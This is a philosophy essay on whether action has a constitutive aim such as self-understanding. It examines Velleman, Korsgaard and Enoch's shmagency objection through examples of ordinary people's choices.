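The fact that liberal states leave so much to markets, which already counted against her comparison of a person with a state, may provide the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that democracies take more control in an emergency. During the Second World War, for example, the American government imposed rationing and managed much of industry directly. Perhaps people should likewise exert that kind of control over themselves only when they have to, as on the night before an examination. On a free Saturday,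 Jeremy could wander from a walk to a bookshop to a bar without any overall purpose, and apart from the headache it would be a good way to spend an evening. Someone who insisted on organizing her whole Saturday under one principle would probably enjoy it less, and she might miss chance meetings like Jeremy's with Neil.

Korsgaard can fairly reply that Jeremy wouldn't have much of a life if every day were like that. The things people care about most, such as friendships and careers, require them to hold on to some ends for years. But this gives a person a reason for only as much unity as her projects need, rather than as much as possible.

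### How far making sense takes us

Intelligibility does more to secure means-end coherence than to secure the other conditions. If Nora said she was practising scales in order to become a lawyer, and had no idea how scales would help, her practising would make no sense to her as a step towards that end. So whatever people do for an end must seem to them to lead towards it. But they can still leave out steps they know are necessary. Larry intends to have his hair cut today and knows he has to leave by noon. At ten to twelve he is watching a film he is enjoying, and he doesn't intend to get up before it ends. He sees a point in watching each minute of it. If he thought about the time, he would have to give up either the haircut or the film, but nothing about the film makes him do so.

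Intelligibility does less to ensure that goals are jointly achievable. Larry can see the point of a haircut, a lunch and a play without adding up what they cost. Once he realises they cost more than the 40 pounds he has, he can't sensibly intend to buy all three, and if he still intended to, his own behaviour ought to puzzle him. But he has to do the sum to see the conflict, and many conflicts between people's goals are much harder to spot. Jeremy, for example, couldn't have known that the bar would give him a headache.

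Nora's case shows that someone's ends can make sense to her without a complete ranking. Her ranking is at least transitive, but intelligible ends don't guarantee transitivity either. Larry might prefer a haircut to a swim because he has an interview coming up, a swim to a nap because it is more fun, and a nap to a haircut because it is less trouble. He has a good reason for each preference, yet the three preferences form a cycle. He could see this by comparing all three options at once, but he may never have occasion to.

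Whether an agent's intelligible ends must fit a recognisable character depends on what we mean by intelligibility. If she only needs to see some good in what she does, she can always act out of character. If she must be able to explain her actions by her motives and traits, as Velleman thinks, her goals will tend to suit the kind of person she takes herself to be. But that fit would not make Jeremy's evening any better spent. If his friends know him as someone who never finishes anything, the evening was typical of him, and he would have found three hours of uninterrupted study harder to explain.

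## The shmagent: whether an agent must care about making sense

Jeremy would have found three hours of study harder to explain than his wasted evening, but few people would call that a reason for him to waste another evening. Velleman seems committed to calling it some reason, because he thinks that action aims at making sense. Even if he is right that everyone who acts has this aim, it doesn't obviously follow that anyone ought to make sense, or even has a reason to.

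### A disappointment in Seattle

One reason to think that all actions share an aim comes from the case of the woman who dreamed all her life of living in Seattle, moved there, and completely regretted it, though she had learned nothing new about the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether the move conflicted with her other ends, or whether she had wanted to live there for the sake of something she no longer cared about, such as going to concerts. But it seems that we could rule out all such explanations and still think the move was a failure. If every action aimed at happiness, for example, we could say that she had failed to achieve it.

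Deliberation is another reason to think that action as such has an aim. Someone deciding what to do is looking for the right answer, and it can be hard to see what would make an answer right if action had no aim.

Kieran Setiya thinks each action aims only at its own particular end, so the woman's move aimed at living in Seattle and succeeded. He can still agree that she chose badly, because people can fall short of a standard without aiming to meet it. A man who practises the trumpet at midnight falls short of what his neighbours expect, whatever he is trying to do. So the woman's regret may show that there is a standard for choosing ends, but it doesn't show that she was aiming to meet it when she moved.

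The case is also an odd one for Velleman to rely on. The move made perfect sense to the woman, since she had wanted it all her life and everybody who knew her could have explained it. She can't explain her regret, but regret isn't an action. If she failed at an aim that all actions share, that aim is more likely to be happiness or the good than self-understanding.

### From an aim to a reason

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, uses chess to show how a constitutive aim might give people reasons. Chess players must aim at checkmate, or at least at a draw, much as Velleman's footballers must try to win. A chess player may also have other aims, such as prolonging an enjoyable game, as long as they make some effort to win or draw.

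Katsafanas adds a principle he calls Success to get from an aim to a reason. It holds that whatever someone aims at sets a standard of success for what she does, and that this standard gives her normative reasons.

A chess player has a reason to move her rook if doing so would bring her closer to checkmate. Similarly, if every action aims at self-understanding, everyone has a reason to act in ways that help them know what they are doing, whatever else they want. Philosophers who argue this way, called *constitutivists*, hope to show that some reasons hold for everybody without relying on normative truths that nothing further explains.

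Katsafanas acknowledges that constitutivists need to say why we should accept Success. It claims that an aim provides a measure of success and that it gives the agent normative reasons. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second. Singh observes in *What's in an Aim?* that Velleman and Katsafanas both think of a constitutive aim as a goal. A goal certainly provides a measure of success. A burglar who aims to open a safe has succeeded once it is open. But he may have no normative reason to open it, and therefore no normative reason to drill.

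### Why act, rather than shmact?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacks the step from the aim to the reason. (Elijah Millgram had raised a similar worry a year earlier.) His objection goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that action has a constitutive aim, and that this aim sets a standard for everything agents do.
2. We can imagine a *shmagent*, who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim. He performs "shmactions", which are very similar to actions.
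3. If we tell him that he isn't acting, he can agree, and ask why he should act rather than shmact.
4. We can't answer by appealing to the standard, because it applies only to agents.
5. So we need to show that he has a reason to be an agent, and this reason must come from somewhere other than the aim of action.
6. So the aim of action can't be the source of all reasons.

Imagine Larry has a double who also gets his hair cut at Gus's before interviews. The double wants tidy hair, but he has no desire to know what he is doing. If he found himself at the swimming pool instead, with no idea why, he wouldn't mind and would go for a swim. When Velleman tells him that he isn't really acting, he replies, in the words of Enoch's shmagent, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent".

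The objection is powerful because Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that the constitutivist has described agency correctly and has derived a standard from it. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates what is still missing with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. The best chess move may be to advance the rook, but the player should get up and run. The rules of chess bear on what she should do only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks agency is similar, so a constitutivist can establish only that *if* someone has a reason to be an agent, he has a reason to act in certain ways.

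Proposing a different aim would not help either. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, imagines a constitutivist who tries to derive reasons from some wider activity, "uberagency", that includes both agency and shmagency. Someone indifferent to uberagency could then ask why he should take part in that. The same objection can be raised at every level, so if it works against Velleman, it works against Korsgaard and everyone else who uses the strategy.

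### Asking for a reason

The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. Korsgaard says that we are "condemned to choice and action". Taken literally, this is false because, as Silverstein points out, people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. Korsgaard and Katsafanas both argue that trying not to act is itself an action, but Silverstein answers that this only shows how we leave agency. He has to do something in his office, such as stand up, before he can leave it, but he can still leave.

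Ferrero defends a subtler version of the reply, which relies on two features of agency. First, agency has the widest jurisdiction of any activity. Playing chess is an exercise of agency, and so are giving it up and wondering whether to give it up. Second, agency is *closed* under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to consider whether to continue, but someone who considers whether to remain an agent is still exercising agency by weighing reasons.

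Ferrero therefore accepts that people can choose to stop being agents. A patient deciding whether to have a general anaesthetic isn't a shmagent, because she is looking for a good enough reason to lose consciousness and will act on it if she finds one. The shmagent, by contrast, claims not to care about agency at all. But if he seriously asks for a reason, he is already taking part in the practice he says he doesn't care about, and if he isn't asking for one, he hasn't challenged anybody.

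Velleman makes a similar point by asking who is supposed to be raising the question. If it is an agent making an "autonomous choice" between agency and shmagency, he already has the aim. If it is a shmagent making what Velleman calls an "autonomish shmoice", he isn't engaged in practical reasoning at all, so he can't demand reasons for acting.

This reply works best against someone who claims not to care about reasons of any kind, and Larry's double doesn't claim that. Ferrero assumes only a very general account of agency, as the capacity to act in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. When the double asks why he should act, he shows that he cares about reasons in this general sense, but not that he cares about understanding himself, unless Velleman is right that caring about reasons amounts to that. So although nobody can ask for reasons without being an agent, this doesn't establish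 that any particular aim is inescapable.

Enoch replies more generally that showing something to be inescapable doesn't justify it. Silverstein illustrates this with a man who is falling from a great height and can't stop. We wouldn't conclude that he ought to be falling. If anything, asking what he ought to do seems out of place when he has no alternative.

A constitutivist may answer that gravity is the wrong comparison, since the falling man can think about his fall from another point of view, whereas nobody can think about reasons for action except as an agent. But this may show only that the shmagent is badly placed to state his challenge. Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) compares the challenge with scepticism about knowledge. Someone who argues against logic has to use logic, which is embarrassing but is not evidence that logic is reliable. Those of us who are agents can ask ourselves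 the shmagent's question even if he can't coherently ask it.

Another comparison is with a country's highest court, some of whose verdicts may be wrong even though nobody can appeal them. Ferrero could reply that a wrong verdict is wrong according to the law, which is distinct from the court, and ask what similarly distinct standard could show that the aim of action was mistaken. Enoch has an answer, because he believes some normative truths don't depend on the nature of agency. Constitutivists adopted their view largely to avoid believing in such truths. So neither side can persuade the other here without first settling whether any reasons exist independently of agents.

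### Reasons for agents who needn't have been agents

Perhaps constitutivists don't have to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. Enoch suggests that a standard for agents would undermine itself if it sometimes required them to give up agency. Silverstein thinks this is a mistake. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades ends his own agency for an excellent reason, and that reason is just as good even though he won't be alive to act on others.

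*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. This is possible in other cases. A man may have become a father by accident and without good reason, but he now has reasons to feed his child. It would be absurd for him to demand a reason to be a father before doing so.

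So Enoch is wrong if he thinks that a standard can never bind us unless we have a reason to fall under it. But the example doesn't show that agency is more like fatherhood than like chess. We accept that the father has reasons because his child's hunger matters, and it would matter to some extent even to a stranger. If Larry's double asks why making sense to himself matters, Velleman needs a comparable answer.

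### Why a house needs a roof

Korsgaard tries to stop the shmagent's question by comparing it with one about building a house. If a builder asks why he should put a roof on the house, we can tell him that without one it won't shelter anybody. If he then asks why a house should shelter people, Korsgaard thinks that he doesn't understand what a house is and that his question doesn't make sense. She holds that action, likewise, is the activity of making oneself into a unified agent, and that anyone who asks why his actions should unify him doesn't understand what an action is.

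This answer will satisfy a builder who has already decided to build a house. Another builder might say that if four walls without a roof don't count as a house, he will call his project a walled garden, and he may have very good reasons for preferring one. Even someone who accepts the standard may not know what to do about it. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, gives the example of a knife that perfectly meets the standard for knives. We may still have conclusive reason to destroy it if somebody is using it as a weapon.

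Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, raises a different difficulty. If giving shelter is both what makes something a house and what makes it a good one, then a building that gives no shelter is not a house at all, so it can't be a bad house. Aristotle accepted this sort of conclusion about eyes, saying that a blind eye is an eye in name only. The parallel conclusion about actions would be that nobody ever acts badly, because behaviour that fails the standard for good action isn't action.

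Korsgaard avoids that conclusion by allowing that actions can unify the agent to different degrees, and that the less an action does so, the less fully it is an action. Silverstein objects that her standard applies only to actions, so the worse someone acts, the less the standard applies to him. Jeremy's drifting would then be open to less criticism than a slightly distracted evening at his desk. Peter Railton complained that when a theory disqualifies bad agents in this way, "this is xenophobia, not criticism".

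Velleman's theory escapes this problem because having an aim is different from achieving it. A man who thinks he ended a friendship on principle, when he really did it out of envy, tried to make sense of himself and failed, but he still acted. One could improve the house comparison in the same way by defining a house as a building that is *for* giving shelter, whether or not it gives any. Silverstein suggests that what a building is for might depend partly on what its designer or builder intended. That allows for bad houses, but it also means the builder could have intended something else.

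### Testing the aim by itself

Velleman also answers the demand for a justification by arguing that the aim of self-understanding validates itself. His standard is to do whatever makes sense, and he thinks that by this standard it makes sense for creatures like us to aim at understanding ourselves. A person who endorses the aim will find his own conduct easier to explain, since he will know that he tries to make sense and will see why he stops, like the walker on Fifth Avenue, when he has lost track of what he is doing.

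This is circular, and many bad standards would pass the same kind of test. A man who relies on horoscopes might consult one about whether to trust them, and read that he should follow his usual sources of advice. Velleman may say that justification has to stop somewhere, and that it is better to stop at a standard that passes its own test than at one that fails. That seems right, but self-understanding doesn't always pass its own test.

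Suppose Ursula is a utilitarian who thinks that the only thing that counts in favour of an action is that it makes people happier. She knows that this conviction is a settled part of her character. Velleman accepted in *Practical Reflection* that people who think of themselves as judging actions only by their consequences will find that it makes no sense to consider anything else. Ursula then considers whether the fact that an action would make sense to her is in itself a reason to do it. The answer that makes most sense for someone like her is no. So she deliberates correctly by Velleman's standard when she concludes that the standard is arbitrary.

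Velleman could point out that people who understand themselves are probably more useful to others. But then Ursula would value self-understanding only as a means to happiness, and he needs her to accept it as the test of what counts as a reason. He could also say that she is mistaken, because it would make more sense for her to endorse an aim she can't get rid of. That might be true of somebody with vaguer opinions, but for Ursula, endorsing the aim would introduce an exception to the one principle that explains nearly everything else she does.

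Her case also raises a problem for Velleman's agreement with Bernard Williams that a person's reasons depend on his motives. Philosophers who accept this usually exclude motives that the person disowns. An addict who hates his craving doesn't have a reason to take the drug just because he craves it. If Ursula disowns the aim of making sense, it shouldn't give her any reasons either. Velleman has said that the inclination towards self-understanding *is* the agent, and perhaps this explains why the actions it guides are Ursula's own, but it doesn't explain why she should let it determine what counts as a reason.

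Silverstein thinks that constitutivists need an account of what reasons *are*, rather than self-validation. This account would reduce being a reason to something we can describe without normative terms. On Velleman's theory, to be a reason for an action is to be something in light of which the action would make sense. If that is the whole truth about reasons, then to ask whether there is any reason to do what makes sense is only to ask whether doing what makes sense would make sense, and the shmagent would have no further question. But Hussain's doubt then becomes crucial, because the man with his last pack of cigarettes can see that his last chance to smoke explains what he is doing, but still denies that it counts in favour of doing it.

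### A less self-centred aim

Schafer, in *Constitutivism about Reasons*, suspects that Korsgaard and Velleman are both wrong to think the aim concerns the agent herself, either her unity or her understanding of herself. People deciding what to do usually think about the world. When Larry is choosing between a haircut and a swim, he thinks about the heat and Monday's interview, and only rarely about what sort of person he is. Schafer proposes that rational thought in general aims at understanding. When we deliberate, we want to understand what to do, how to do it, and why.

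Ursula has no obvious objection to this aim, since she too wants to know what to do and why. Schafer recognises that such an account may look circular. Velleman would have the related complaint that trying to understand what to do, without a more definite idea of what makes something a reason, seems too much like hunting for "the quarry" without knowing that it is a fox.

The more definite a proposed aim is, the more easily a sensible person can reject it. We can easily imagine a sensible person who doesn't accept self-understanding as the test of her reasons. Nobody can sensibly reject the aim of doing what there is reason to do, but that aim is too indefinite to help Larry choose between Gus's and the pool.

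### How agents act and how they should

Enoch's objection concerns the authority of the aim, so it doesn't challenge Velleman's description of how people act. Everyone who acts could be trying to understand himself even if nobody has any reason to, just as everyone could want to be admired without having a reason to. The objection doesn't affect the Intelligibility Constraint either, because the constraint is only the claim that whatever people do for a reason is intelligible to them, not that they ought to find it intelligible.

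The shmagent still raises another problem for Velleman. If we can imagine someone who is just like an agent except that he lacks the aim, we may begin to doubt that the aim is part of agency. When we ask Larry's double why he is on the bus, he says he is going to get his hair cut. He gets off at the right stop, and if Gus has shut for the day he looks for another barber. Anscombe's question applies to him and he can answer it, so it seems perverse to deny that he is acting on purpose. Velleman can call this "mere activity", but most people would give it as an example of action.

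The example of the double shows at most that someone could act without *wanting* to make sense to himself, which doesn't mean that someone could act for a reason with no idea what he was doing or what for. If the double found himself at the pool with no idea why, he would be in much the same position as Dave in the road, and we would have to look for the cause of his being there without expecting to find his reason.

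The shmagent's question can also be raised about means-end coherence. When we point out to Larry that he must leave by noon to get his haircut and doesn't intend to, he may say that he doesn't mind being incoherent. Bratman can remind him what intentions are for, but Larry may answer that he is happy with "shmintentions", which settle nothing. We may not be able to prove that he has a reason to prefer intentions, but he will still be watching his film after noon and won't get his hair cut.
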